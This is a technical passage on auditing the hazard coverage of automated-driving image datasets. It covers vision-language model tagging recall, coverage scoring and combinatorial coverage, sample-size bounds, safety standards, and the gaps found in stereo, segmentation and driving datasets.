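The ten classifiers needed thousands of hand-graded images, and each handles only one broad cluster. A vision-language model, which takes an image and written instructions and answers in text, can look for a hazard from a description without any training examples. Researchers call this zero-shot use, and it suits a checklist with many rare entries.

Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested this with a list of 232 concepts that can matter for an automated car's ODD. The list covers signs, road markings, scenery and weather. The concepts closest to visual hazards are its 42 "trigger conditions", such as a sign that is hard to read. For each concept, the team chose ten images that show it clearly, 2,320 in all, and checked whether the model named the concept.

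Recall depended heavily on how the instructions were written. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had a recall of 0.40 when given all 232 concepts in one flat list. Asking it to check its own answers lowered recall slightly, to 0.36. Splitting the list among five "experts", such as one for weather and one for signs, raised recall to 0.59, and adding detailed step-by-step reasoning instructions raised it to 0.73. The best version used about 24,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of instructions and submitted each image five times, while the flat list used about 1,400 tokens and one submission.

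Ünal and colleagues then gave the best instructions to four models:

| Model | All 232 concepts | Trigger conditions | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

With a recall of 0.72, a model misses about 118 of the 420 images of trigger conditions. The effect on coverage depends on how many images of a hazard the dataset contains. If there is only one, the audit will wrongly report a gap in 28% of cases. If there are three and the misses are independent, the model has about a 2% chance (0.28³) of missing them all. But misses are often not independent, because images of the same hazard may be difficult for the same reason.

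These figures don't measure how often a model names a hazard that isn't in the image. Each image is labelled only with its main concept, though it may show several others, so the labels can't settle whether anything else the model names is wrong. The study could therefore measure recall but not precision, and a model would not be penalised for naming too many hazards. A second test, on the Mapillary Vistas dataset, measured precision at 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it concerned common things such as buildings and standard signs. The 2,320 images were also mostly taken in daylight and chosen to be clear, so a typical test dataset will probably be harder.

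Ünal and colleagues conclude that the models are not reliable enough to monitor the ODD from inside a moving car, but are useful for checks in advance, with people watching for mistakes. All four models date from 2024 or 2025. Newer ones may well do better, so a team should test the model it uses.

### Fog at night and snow on the ground

An average recall can hide conditions in which a model almost always fails. Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, show this with Seeing Through Fog, a dataset from northern Europe in which every image has a weather label. They took 100 images for each combination of four kinds of weather with day or night and asked models to name the weather. An answer of "fog" counted as correct for both light and dense fog. The accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, was:

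| Weather label | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 89% | 90% |
| Dense fog | 96% | 65% |
| Light fog | 56% | 9% |
| Clear | 75% | 21% |

The mean is 79% by day and 46% at night. The two other models did even worse on light fog at night, with 4% and 5%. A dataset could contain hundreds of images of light fog at night and still appear to have hardly any. Applying one recall figure for "fog" to the whole dataset would not correct this, because the right figure depends on how many of the images are of this kind. The auditor has to estimate error rates separately for day and night. It would also help to have people look at the 91 images that the model got wrong, because the fog in some of them may be too faint for a person to notice, which would make them unusable as test images for fog.

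Of the 200 images labeled "clear", the model tagged 53 as "snow", and for 47 of these it also described the road as covered in snow. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the category may mean different things in the dataset and in the model's output, because the label describes what is falling, while the model may be responding to what lies on the ground. If all 47 tags are correct in that sense, the model's accuracy on "clear" images rises from 48% to about 72%.

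Falling snow and a snow-covered road are different entries in a hazard audit. WildDash puts the first in its particles cluster and the second under road coverage, so an image tagged only "snow" could be counted under the wrong one. It is safer to use the checklist's wording and ask separately whether snowflakes are visible in the air and whether snow covers the road. The instructions in this test did ask about the road surface separately, and the confusion still occurred, so a person should check a sample of the answers.

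Some developers already rely on tags of this kind without such a check. *M4World* (2026), a system that generates driving video, uses a fully automatic process in which Qwen3-VL describes the weather and time of day from the first frame of each clip. A few wrong descriptions may do little harm in training data, but an audit that relied on first-frame tags would miss rain that starts halfway through a clip, or low sun as the car leaves a tunnel.

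### Water and snow on the windshield

Rain is hard to find in WildDash because the drops often appear on the windshield rather than in the air. A newer dataset, described in *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues, 2026), labels these cases separately. It contains 503,875 images from 227 public videos, labeled for 12 attributes that include weather type, glare, road spray, water on the windshield and snow on the windshield. Three people labeled every image, and the majority label was used. If all three disagreed, the team marked the attribute as unknown or left it out.

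The best of the small classifiers trained on the images reached an F1 above 0.99 for both water and snow on the windshield, and 0.98 to 0.99 for road spray and glare. None of these classifiers is a vision-language model.

These scores probably overstate how well the classifier would do on new videos. Every video supplied images for both training and testing, so the classifier may partly be recognising the video. The training images from a video are about 63 frames apart on average, or about two seconds if the video runs at 30 frames per second. A test image will often have a training image from a second or so earlier, showing the same windshield and perhaps the same drops.

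Ouattara and colleagues tested their classifiers on three outside datasets, but only for weather type, because they had no established datasets for the other attributes. The same classifier's F1 for weather type fell from 0.99 to between 0.81 and 0.98. These results don't show how well it would detect water on an unfamiliar windshield. A team could find out by labeling a few hundred of its own images by hand.

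Ouattara and colleagues also describe intensity labels as highly subjective, since people disagree about where "medium" ends and "high" begins. They are now linking road-camera images to measurements from nearby weather stations. This will measure rainfall more reliably, but WildDash's severity levels depend on how the rain affects the image. Heavy rain on a freshly wiped windscreen may affect the image less than drizzle on a dirty one.

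### What people still have to check

Software can sort a large dataset so that people look first at the images most likely to match an entry. It can also calculate the size of a marked area and the share of that area that has ground truth. Its flags alone should not be used to conclude that a hazard is covered, because software that wrongly flags 1% of images will produce about 100 flags in a dataset of 10,000 images that does not contain the hazard.

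Confirming a hazard takes little work. A person goes through the flagged images until they find one that matches the entry's wording, is large enough and has ground truth in the right place. A second person then checks that image. A list of 117 entries may require looking at a few hundred images.

Confirming that a hazard is missing takes much more work, because someone has to look at the images the software didn't flag. If none of 300 such images, picked at random, shows the hazard, the auditor can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 1% of the unflagged images. In a set of 10,000, that could still be nearly 100 images, so random checks alone can't rule out a rare hazard. It makes sense to also search where the hazard is most likely, such as recordings from cold mornings if the hazard is fog, or images that the software almost flagged. If these searches find nothing, the report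 should state that the team did not find the hazard and how many images people looked at.

If the team needs to know how many images show a hazard, it should check a sample from the dataset it is auditing rather than use error rates from another one. In the earlier case of 300 flags among 10,000 images, people look at all 300 and confirm 150. They also look at 500 of the 9,700 unflagged images, chosen at random, and find the hazard in nine. That rate implies about 175 missed images, for a total of 325. The number of missed images could reasonably be from 90 to 330, so the team may want to check more unflagged images. So far it has looked at 800 images instead of 10,000 and confirmed 159 examples. If the dataset contains both day and night scenes, the team should draw the 500 from each in known proportions, so that a failure like the one with light fog at night shows up in the sample.

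## Scoring coverage and deciding how much is enough

Once people have confirmed which hazards a dataset contains, the auditor can calculate the basic score:

hazard coverage = checklist entries with at least one usable image / relevant checklist entries.

An image is usable if it matches the entry's wording, shows the hazard over a large enough area and has ground truth for that area. The hard part of scoring coverage is deciding which entries belong in the denominator and how much one image per entry is worth.

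### How the denominator changes the score

In their 2015 audit, Zendel and colleagues found 76 hazards in the 194 image pairs of KITTI. The experts had judged 289 catalogue entries relevant and left 106 undecided. The paper gives only counts, and the percentages below follow from them by division:

| Denominator | Entries | KITTI's coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant entries | 289 | 26% |
| Relevant and unjudged entries | 395 | 19% |
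| Whole catalogue | 947 | 8% |

The 8% score understates KITTI's coverage because more than half of the catalogue is irrelevant to the task. The 26% is the usual score, but it leaves out the 106 unjudged entries. Coverage would be 19% if all of these were relevant and missing, and (76 + 106) / 395, or 46%, if all were relevant and present. Reporting the 26% with this range is more honest than reporting it alone.

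The score also gives every entry the same weight. Missing fog lowers it by 1/289, about 0.3 percentage points, the same as missing an obscure lens reflection. A team could weight the entries by how common or dangerous they are, but people would argue about the weights. It is simpler to require a few specific hazards, whatever the total score, and to publish the list of missing entries with the score.

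### Depth, severity and combinations

The KITTI count doesn't show how often each hazard occurs, because a hazard with one image and a hazard with 50 both count as found. An auditor who has counted the images can raise the requirement from one image to k:

coverage at depth k = relevant entries with at least k usable images / relevant entries.

Setting k = 1 gives the basic score. Counting separate recordings as well as images helps, since 30 neighbouring frames from one foggy drive provide little more coverage than one.

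Coverage of each hazard should be counted separately by severity. If annotators grade each hazard as none, low or high, every hazard has two cells, low and high, and the score is the share of these cells with at least k images. If k is 40 or less, a dataset with 40 images of thin haze and none of dense fog fills one of the two cells for fog.

The third gap concerns combinations of hazards, some of which are much worse together. Drops on a windscreen may hardly matter by day, but at night they spread light from oncoming headlights across the image. Glare can remove the little contrast that made a half-hidden pedestrian visible.

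Software testers measure this with combinatorial coverage. They describe each test by several parameters, each with a few possible values, and count which values occur together:

pairwise coverage = pairs of values that occur together in some test / all valid pairs of values.

They can count triples or larger groups in the same way. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2012) point out in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* that any set of tests covers some combinations, so the measure also works for tests that nobody designed with combinations in mind. Most image datasets are of this kind.

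For WildDash, the parameters are the ten clusters and the values are the three severity levels. There are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs of clusters, and each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of levels, which makes 45 × 9 = 405 cells. Each image fills 45 cells, one for each pair.

A score based on all 405 cells can mislead, because "none" counts as a level. For example, a dataset could contain one clear image and, for each cluster, two images that show only that hazard, one at the low level and one at the high level. These 21 images would fill five of the nine cells for every pair of clusters, or 225 of 405 cells (56%), although no image shows two hazards at once. The auditor should therefore also compute a separate score for the 180 cells (four for each of the 45 pairs) in which both hazards are present, which would be zero for this dataset.

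The same caution applies to the 89.8% pairwise coverage that Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues measured for the Cityscapes training images in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*. Their parameters were 34 label classes, each either present or absent, so an image with neither a tunnel nor a caravan also counts as covering one combination of those two classes.

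Gladisch and colleagues also tested how much planning helps. They described a scene in which a child crosses the road in front of a car, using ten parameters such as time of day, rain and the state of the road. The description allows 9,216 different scenes and 321 valid pairs of values. A planning tool covered all 321 pairs with 21 scenes. When the team drew scenes at random, 21 scenes missed about 28 pairs on average, 50 missed about three, and it took around 100 to cover nearly all of them. Ordinary driving would probably need far more scenes, because fog is rarer than clear air on real roads, whereas random draws presumably pick the two about equally often. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues note that real recordings also depend on chance, and they propose filling coverage gaps with synthetic images.

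A single percentage does not show whether the gaps are spread out or concentrated in a few pairs. NIST, the US standards institute, reports how coverage varies across pairs for a set of spacecraft tests with 82 variables. The tests covered every combination of values for 82% of the pairs, and at least three quarters of the combinations for about 98%. An auditor could report the same breakdown for the 45 pairs of clusters. This is hardly feasible for fine entries, since a list of 117 has 6,786 pairs even without severity levels.

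A recent experiment on a different task suggests that a system that handles each hazard alone can still fail on combinations. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) asked models questions about photographs and altered the photograph, the wording of the question, or both. Two Qwen models each answered some questions correctly in all 40 tests with a single change. Each model got between 26% and 29% of those questions wrong in at least one of 400 tests that combined two changes. The share looks large because each question had 400 chances to fail, and fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined tests failed. But the failures were real, and an average over all tests would have hidden them.

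Testing only the strongest combinations missed failures too. Among the questions that also passed all 25 combinations at full strength, 11% to 14% failed at some other strength, possibly because Wan and Wang generated each strength separately, so a milder set of typing errors could fall on different words. In photographs, the harm similarly depends on where in the image a hazard falls, so severe images are a poor substitute for mild ones.

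Testing the strongest combinations first found failures faster than aiming for full pairwise coverage. With 25 tests per question, it found 65% to 68% of the affected questions, compared with 53% to 57% for test sets designed for pairwise coverage. Pairwise coverage is useful for describing what a dataset contains, but a team with time for only a few tests may do better to start with the combinations it is most worried about.

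If the training images carry the same tags, the team can also check which test combinations are new to the system. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines *set difference coverage* as the share of combinations in the test data that do not occur in the training data. If the test images contain 120 combinations of hazards and 30 of them are missing from the training images, set difference coverage is 25%. If it is zero, the tests contain no new combinations, so good results would be weak evidence of how well the system handles new ones.

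### An invented audit

The following dataset is invented. It has 400 road images, and the checklist has five hazards:

| Hazard | Images graded "low" | Images graded "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 60 | 40 |
| Occlusion | 45 | 15 |
| Glare | 9 | 0 |
| Wet windscreen | 4 | 0 |
| Fog | 1 | 0 |

Darkness and occlusion occur together at every combination of low and high. Two of the glare images also show slight occlusion, and all four images of a wet windscreen come from one drive at dusk, which counts as low darkness. No other hazards occur together.

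| Measure | Cells filled | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards with at least one image | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| Hazards with at least 30 images | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Hazard and level with at least 10 images | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Two hazards together, at each combination of low and high | 6 of 40 | 15% |

The team has only one picture of thin fog, taken by day with a dry windscreen and nothing hidden. A report that gave only the first line would be correct, but a reader could easily conclude from it that the team had tested its system in fog. If the auditor included the level "none" in the last measure, the score would rise from 15% to 48% (43 of 90 cells).

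The thresholds of 30 and 10 images are arbitrary here. A team can choose better ones by working out what it could conclude if the system passed every test.

### How many images a hazard needs

Suppose a system fails on an unknown share p of all foggy images. The chance that it passes n independent tests in fog is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

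(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. It is good for about 30 tests or more, but the exact formula is better for fewer.

| Tests passed, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

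If the system passes on one foggy image, the team still cannot rule out that it fails on 94% of foggy images. One image per hazard shows that the dataset includes the hazard, but it gives almost no evidence that the system is robust to it.

Small numbers of tests are more useful for finding serious weaknesses. If a system fails on 20% of foggy images, 15 independent tests have a 96% chance of showing at least one failure. Murschitz's aim for WildDash of more than 15 images per hazard and severity level therefore makes sense for finding common failures, but it would not show that failures are rare. One failure in 30 tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 9.5% to about 15%.

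The calculation assumes the tests are independent. Thirty frames from one drive share the same fog, road and camera, so they may provide little more evidence than one test. It also assumes the images are a random sample of the conditions the bound is meant to describe. If an analyst picked the 30 most obvious examples of fog from a collection, the bound does not apply to the fog drivers meet.

The team also has to define a failure before it runs the tests. Segmentation produces a score for each image rather than a pass or fail, so the team might count an IoU below 0.5 for pedestrians as a failure. If it chooses the threshold after seeing the results, it can make almost any system pass.

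Different methods give slightly different bounds. Two people checked 300 of Wan and Wang's reworded questions and found that none had changed in meaning. The formula above would put the upper bound on faulty questions at 1.0%, but Wan and Wang used another common method, the Wilson interval, which gives 1.3%. The difference is unimportant here, but a team that has to stay below a fixed limit should state its method in advance.

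A bound of 1% for each of 117 checklist entries would take 35,100 images if each image counted toward only one entry. Each bound would still have up to a 5% chance of being too low, so on average up to about six of the 117 could be too low. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, call it infeasible to test on datasets large enough to cover all real situations, and argue for limiting the test data while still covering the critical inputs. This suggests setting the number of images separately for each hazard in an audit. A team might want 300 images of low sun, which is common and can hide a pedestrian, but accept ten of a rare lens reflection.

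### What the standards ask for

Safety standards mostly leave these numbers to the developer. The main standard for road vehicles is ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers systems that can cause harm even though no part is broken, such as a camera system that works as designed but cannot cope with low sun. Under the standard, developers look for triggering conditions related to the sensors and judge whether the system's response to them is acceptable.

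*Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the car industry standards association ASAM, defines a triggering condition as a specific condition in a driving scenario that sets off a system reaction and may lead to a hazardous event. Many entries on a hazard checklist could be triggering conditions. Glare, for example, is one if it can make the car fail to detect a pedestrian and drive on, but the team can't judge that from the image alone.

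According to ASAM, developers have to show that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to encounter unknown unsafe ones. A hazard audit helps with the first task by identifying which known conditions the test data contains. It helps little with the second because it only checks for hazards already on its list. The second task requires recordings that the team did not select by hazard.

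ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in road vehicles, deals with datasets directly. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes how to apply it. Developers carry out safety analyses of a dataset's requirements, design and implementation, and add requirements where they find a gap. HAZOP is one of four methods the paper discusses for these analyses. Its guide word "no" might lead a team to notice that a dataset has no pedestrians at night.

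The document also lists properties a safe dataset should have, including completeness, representativeness and independence. Completeness includes covering the defined range of inputs and the safety-critical scenarios. Independence means that information does not leak between datasets, as it can when training and test frames come from the same videos.

Abbaspour and colleagues want requirements that a team can check, such as at least 2,200 real frames in a test dataset, or at least 10,000 fully annotated images for training and validation. Such requirements are easy to verify, but 2,200 frames of an empty road in dry weather would meet the first one. A requirement based on the checklist would be more useful, such as "at least 30 images with fog that reduces visibility with distance, from at least ten drives, with ten or more at each severity level".

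### Representativeness and completeness

Aviation has gone further in separating two meanings of "enough data". EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, expects the test data for a machine learning system to be as complete and representative as necessary across the system's whole ODD. Data is complete if it contains all the relevant combinations of conditions, and representative if it contains the conditions in the proportions that the ODD prescribes.

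*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, August 2026) turns EASA's objectives into a procedure with two checks. The first tests whether the data is representative, and more data is added until it is. The second tests whether the data is complete. The paper carries out only the first check, using 1.97 million rows of simulated aircraft encounters. The rows contain numbers such as height and speed, not images, but the method could be adapted to hazard tags.

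For each parameter, the team writes down a target distribution. It takes this from real data if possible, and otherwise from simulations, statistical assumptions or expert judgement. It divides the parameter's range into bins and checks that every bin contains at least one sample. It then compares the proportions, partly with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = sum over all bins of P × log(P / Q),

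where P is a bin's share in the target and Q its share in the data. D is zero if the two distributions are the same. Stefani and colleagues rate values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.50 or more as a failure. These limits are their own guidance, since EASA does not set any.

In their results, the two properties differed widely for the difference in height between two aircraft. The data filled 90% of the bins, but most of it was within 500 feet of zero, while the target spread out to 2,800 feet. D was 1.04, a clear failure. The target was partly responsible, because the team had assumed a broad normal distribution and real encounters may well cluster near zero. The same data scored "good" on a second measure, Cramér's V. Whether data counts as representative therefore depends on the target and the measure, just as a coverage score depends on the checklist.

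The completeness check comes from a companion paper, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). The team divides each parameter into bins, removes combinations that are impossible or harmless, and requires at least one sample in every remaining combination. In the example, the data covered 6,455 of 192,000 combinations, or 3.36%. After the team removed cases such as aircraft already moving apart, it covered 2,001 of 76,416, or 2.62%. Removing combinations usually raises a coverage score, but here it lowered the score because it eliminated about 69% of the covered combinations and only 60% of all combinations. Stefani and colleagues stress that a sample in a bin shows that the team tested that case, not that the system behaved correctly.

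For visual hazards, the two aims pull in opposite directions. Suppose that 1% of driving takes place in fog. With this invented figure, natural logarithms and the ratings from the August paper, four test sets would compare as follows:

| Share of images with fog | D | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.08 | Good |
| 1% | 0 | Excellent |
| 20% | 0.18 | Moderate |
| 50% | 0.64 | Fail |

The set without fog gets a better rating than the set with 20%. (To avoid dividing by zero, the method treats an empty bin as holding a millionth of the data.) The method would still reject the set without fog, because it requires a sample in every bin before using D. But adding one foggy image would meet that requirement, and one image is hardly any use for testing.

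A test set that mirrors normal driving contains few hazards, and rare ones may be missing. If a hazard occurs in one of every 10,000 images, such a set of 5,000 images has only about a 39% chance of containing it. The team would need around 300,000 images to get 30 examples, and far more for combinations of rare hazards.

A hazard-rich test set can overstate how often a system will fail on the road. Suppose a system fails on 20% of images with glare and 1% of all others. If half of the test images show glare, the overall failure rate is 10.5%. If glare occurs in 2% of real driving, the rate on the road is 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.4%. The team can make this correction only if it knows how common glare is and its glare images resemble the glare that drivers meet. The images in a hazard audit often don't, because analysts choose those in which the hazard is strongest.

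Stefani and colleagues check representativeness first because any data added to correct the proportions also changes which combinations occur. Adding rare combinations to make the data complete then changes the proportions again, so the team may have to repeat the first check. A very large dataset could pass both checks, but one that size is seldom affordable for rare hazards in annotated images.

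In practice, the team should keep two test sets. A random sample of normal driving estimates the failure rate on the road and may reveal hazards that nobody had listed. A second set, chosen by hazard, shows how the system performs in conditions that are rare or absent in the first. The team should report the two results separately, because an average would measure neither the failure rate on the road nor performance on the hazards.

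### What to publish with the score

Another team can compare its coverage with a published score only if the audit report states:

- the version of the catalogue, the task and the ODD
- how many entries were relevant, how many the experts could not judge, and how many they removed and why
- what counted as a usable image, including the minimum area and the ground truth required
- who or what marked the images, and how many people confirmed each match
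- the number of images and separate recordings for each hazard and severity level
- which combinations the auditor counted, and whether "none" was one of the levels
- whether the team sampled the images at random or selected them for their hazards
- the hazard IDs of all covered and missing entries.

The last item is the most useful when two audits used different checklists. A reader can then calculate coverage for only the entries that both lists contain. The report should give each entry's wording along with its number, so that the reader can see whether both teams looked for the same thing.

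## Gaps found in stereo, segmentation and driving datasets

Zendel and colleagues published two audits based on the CV-HAZOP catalogue, both of stereo datasets. In each, people searched the images for every entry on a checklist. For segmentation and driving datasets, most of the evidence comes from labels such as "rain" or "night", which cover only a few hazards. A missing label is also weaker evidence of a gap than a failed search, because the hazard may be in the images but untagged.

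### The 2015 stereo audit

The first audit compared two sets of indoor scenes from Middlebury with the road scenes of KITTI:

| Dataset | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 relevant entries | Ground truth inside the hazard outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% | 92.5% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% | 91.2% |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 | 26% | 37.4% |

Zendel and colleagues attribute KITTI's lead to its size and its uncontrolled setting. Recordings from a moving car have defects that a laboratory avoids, such as motion blur and windscreen reflections. But size explains little of the variation between datasets in the table. Middlebury 2014 has 23 more hazards than Middlebury 2006, despite having three fewer image pairs. It also has three-quarters as many hazards as KITTI with about an eighth of the images, and far more of its hazardous areas have ground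 truth.

Most of the hazards found were situations that cause overexposure, underexposure, too little texture or occlusion. All three datasets lacked many of the effects caused by the air, the sensor or several light sources acting together. The paper doesn't give the number of hazards missing from all three, but it must be between 122 and 213 of the 289 entries (42% to 74%). The lower figure assumes that no hazard occurred in more than one dataset, so the three together covered 34 + 57 + 76 = 167 entries. The higher figure assumes that KITTI, with 76, contained every hazard found in the other two.

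The experts needed only one example of each hazard per dataset. They marked hazards in 62 of the KITTI pairs, and the other 132 may well contain further examples of the same hazards.

### The 2017 stereo audit

For the second audit, Zendel and colleagues surveyed 28 stereo datasets and kept those that were public, had ground truth and contained at least ten test images. This left five groups: the Middlebury sets, KITTI 2012 and 2015, HCI Training (real recordings of difficult road scenes), Sintel (scenes from an animated film) and Freiburg (computer-generated driving and animation).

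The analysts accepted 76 matches to the list of 117 hazards: 16 each in HCI, Sintel and Freiburg, and 14 each in KITTI and Middlebury. Some hazards appeared in more than one of the five, so the matches cover only 48 distinct hazards, or 41% of the list. None of the five covers more than 14% alone.

KITTI's count fell from 76 hazards to 14, even though the audit included 200 more KITTI pairs than before. The checklist was much shorter and more strictly worded this time, and the analysts set aside another 12 KITTI matches as doubtful, so the drop does not mean that the images had become easier.

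Dataset size again made little difference. Freiburg has 35,454 images with ground truth and Middlebury has about 60, yet Freiburg covers only two more hazards. The comparison is slightly unfair to Freiburg, because the analysts skipped its scenes of flying objects, which were too chaotic to evaluate in a reasonable time.

Of the 69 entries without an accepted match, 50 had no match at all and 19 had only doubtful ones. The lists of matches that Zendel and colleagues give in the supplement show where these gaps lie. They contain 47 distinct hazards, one fewer than the paper reports, so the table has 51 missing entries instead of 50:

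| Where the hazard arises | Entries | Found | Only doubtful matches | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light sources | 19 | 12 | 1 | 6 |
| Air or another medium | 10 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| A single object | 25 | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| Several objects | 29 | 11 | 8 | 10 |
| Camera optics and mechanics | 25 | 9 | 2 | 14 |
| Camera electronics | 9 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 117 | 47 | 19 | 51 |

(Two entries have a doubtful match but also appear on the published list of missing tests. They count as missing here.)

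Eight of the 19 doubtful entries concern reflections, glare spots or transparent objects. Another five concern repeated patterns, such as a house front with a regular grid of windows, where the algorithm can match the wrong window. The supplement doesn't give the reason for each rejection, and the remedy depends on the reason. A match without ground truth needs better measurements, one that covers too small an area needs a closer picture, and one that the experts disagreed about may only need clearer wording. HCI accounts for 30 of the 65 doubtful matches, so it may be the best place to look for extra coverage without recording anything new.

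Of the 47 covered hazards, 26 have an accepted match in only one of the five dataset groups. Fog is one of them. Its only accepted image is an animated one from Sintel, so a team that tested only on the other four groups would have had no accepted image of fog.

### The 32 missing tests

Zendel and colleagues published 32 of the missing hazards as suggestions for new datasets. They classed 16 as border cases and 16 as negative test cases. Here are some of them:

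| HID | Type | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Border | Several lamps at regular intervals along the same image row |
| 310 | Border | Two similar objects of different sizes that look equally large because one is farther away |
| 754 | Border | A clear rainbow in mist or haze |
| 803 | Border | Two cameras with a field of view of more than 135 degrees |
| 916 | Negative | Dust or dried mud on one lens that blurs part of the image |
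| 921 | Negative | A crack across the centre of the lens |
| 933 | Negative | Rolling shutter distortion |
| 1094 | Negative | One of the two cameras slightly out of focus |
| 1105 | Negative | Reflections between lens elements that create a copy of an object |
| 1261 | Negative | One camera that delivers a negative image |

A rolling shutter records an image row by row instead of all at once. A car crossing the view moves a little between the first row and the last, so its vertical edges lean in the image.

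Half of the 32 tests concern the camera, including 12 of the 16 negative ones. This may be because people who record a dataset clean the lenses, check the focus and discard bad recordings, whereas a car in daily use has to work with whatever its camera records.

Some of the missing tests are easy to make. A team can create a pair with one negative image by inverting the brightness of one image in an existing pair. Another test uses the same picture for both cameras, which only requires copying a file. Capturing a rainbow with a calibrated stereo camera depends more on luck.

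The list describes gaps in five groups of datasets as they stood in 2017, and some of the missing hazards may have appeared in other datasets. Zendel and colleagues left out SYNTHIA and Oxford RobotCar because of their size. SYNTHIA contains computer-generated street scenes in different light and weather, and the RobotCar team drove the same route through Oxford throughout the year. These two would have been good places to look for the seven missing air hazards. Zendel and colleagues also excluded an older HCI set of 462 images of difficult road scenes because it did not meet their requirement for ground truth.

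### What the labels of driving datasets document

Tu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *DriveDiTFit*, compared the weather and time of day in five driving datasets. Their figures, in percent, are:

| Condition | KITTI | nuScenes | Waymo | Zenseact | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or cloudy | 100 | 78.1 | 99.4 | 80.2 | 66.0 |
| Rain | – | 21.9 | 0.6 | 15.7 | 6.9 |
| Snow | – | – | – | 2.0 | 7.8 |
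| Fog | – | – | – | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Day | 100 | 88.4 | 81.0 | 77.3 | 52.6 |
| Night | – | 11.6 | 9.9 | 19.0 | 40.4 |
| Dawn or dusk | – | – | 9.1 | 3.6 | 7.2 |

No dataset has the best coverage of every hazard. BDD100K, a collection of driving videos from US cities, has by far the most night scenes but hardly any fog. If its 0.1% fog share applies to the 70,000 training images, about 70 of them show fog, though rounding alone could put the number anywhere from 35 to 105. Its weather shares add up to only 80.8%, so the table gives no weather for about one image in five.

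The bad weather in BDD100K is mostly rain and snow, so two recent papers that seem to disagree about the dataset are both right. *Datasets for Lane Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) recommends it partly for its large amount of bad weather, while *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) describes it as short of fog.

A wider but cruder comparison comes from Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *All You Need for Object Detection*, who marked which of six conditions each of 36 driving datasets contains:

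| Condition | Datasets marked as containing it |
|---|---|
| Night | 33 |
| Rain | 32 |
| Fog | 6 |
| Snow | 6 |
| Wet roads | 5 |
| Glare | 3 |

Coverage in the first two rows is weaker than it looks because the datasets are not all independent. Six of them consist wholly or partly of nuScenes images with added questions and answers, so the same night and rain scenes count up to seven times. The ticks also don't measure quantity. Waymo has one for rain although only 0.6% of it is rainy, and Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues advise in their text that people who need adverse weather use other datasets. Four of the six datasets with fog are computer simulations.

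Some entries in the survey's table are probably wrong. The survey marks BDD100K as having no snow and Zenseact as having no fog, while Tu and colleagues report 7.8% snow in BDD100K and 2.1% fog in Zenseact. The survey also describes RoScenes, a set of motorway images from roadside cameras, as limited to sunny conditions, but ticks both night and rain for it. An auditor can use such a table to decide which datasets to open first, but shouldn't copy its entries into an audit.

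### Segmentation datasets and the need for the right ground truth

Neither the survey's table of conditions nor the comparison by Tu and colleagues includes Cityscapes, Mapillary Vistas, the Indian Driving Dataset or ACDC, four datasets that matter for segmentation.

Cityscapes covers 50 cities in spring, summer and autumn, and *A-BDD* (Assion, Gressner and colleagues, 2024) describes its images as mostly taken in fair weather. Mapillary Vistas, which contains street photographs from around the world, and the Indian Driving Dataset have more varied scenes, but that variety doesn't show that any particular hazard is present. A team that wants to know what share of the images in these two datasets show each type of weather should tag the images itself.

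ACDC was made for bad conditions and has 4,006 images, about 1,000 each of fog, night, rain and snow. Each is paired with a picture of the same place in good weather, which helps to separate the effect of the weather from that of the street. The good-weather pictures have no annotations, however, so a team would have to label them before scoring a system on both.

A dataset can contain many images of a hazard but few that are usable for a given task. BDD100K has detailed segmentation labels for only about 10,000 images. Assion and colleagues found fewer than 100 rainy images among these, where a 6.9% share would be 690, and fewer than 20 with fog. Zenseact has over 100,000 frames, so its 2.1% of fog could amount to more than 2,000, twice as many as ACDC has. But its pixel labels cover only lane markings, road paint and the car's own road area, so those frames can't be used to test whether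 a system segments pedestrians correctly in fog.

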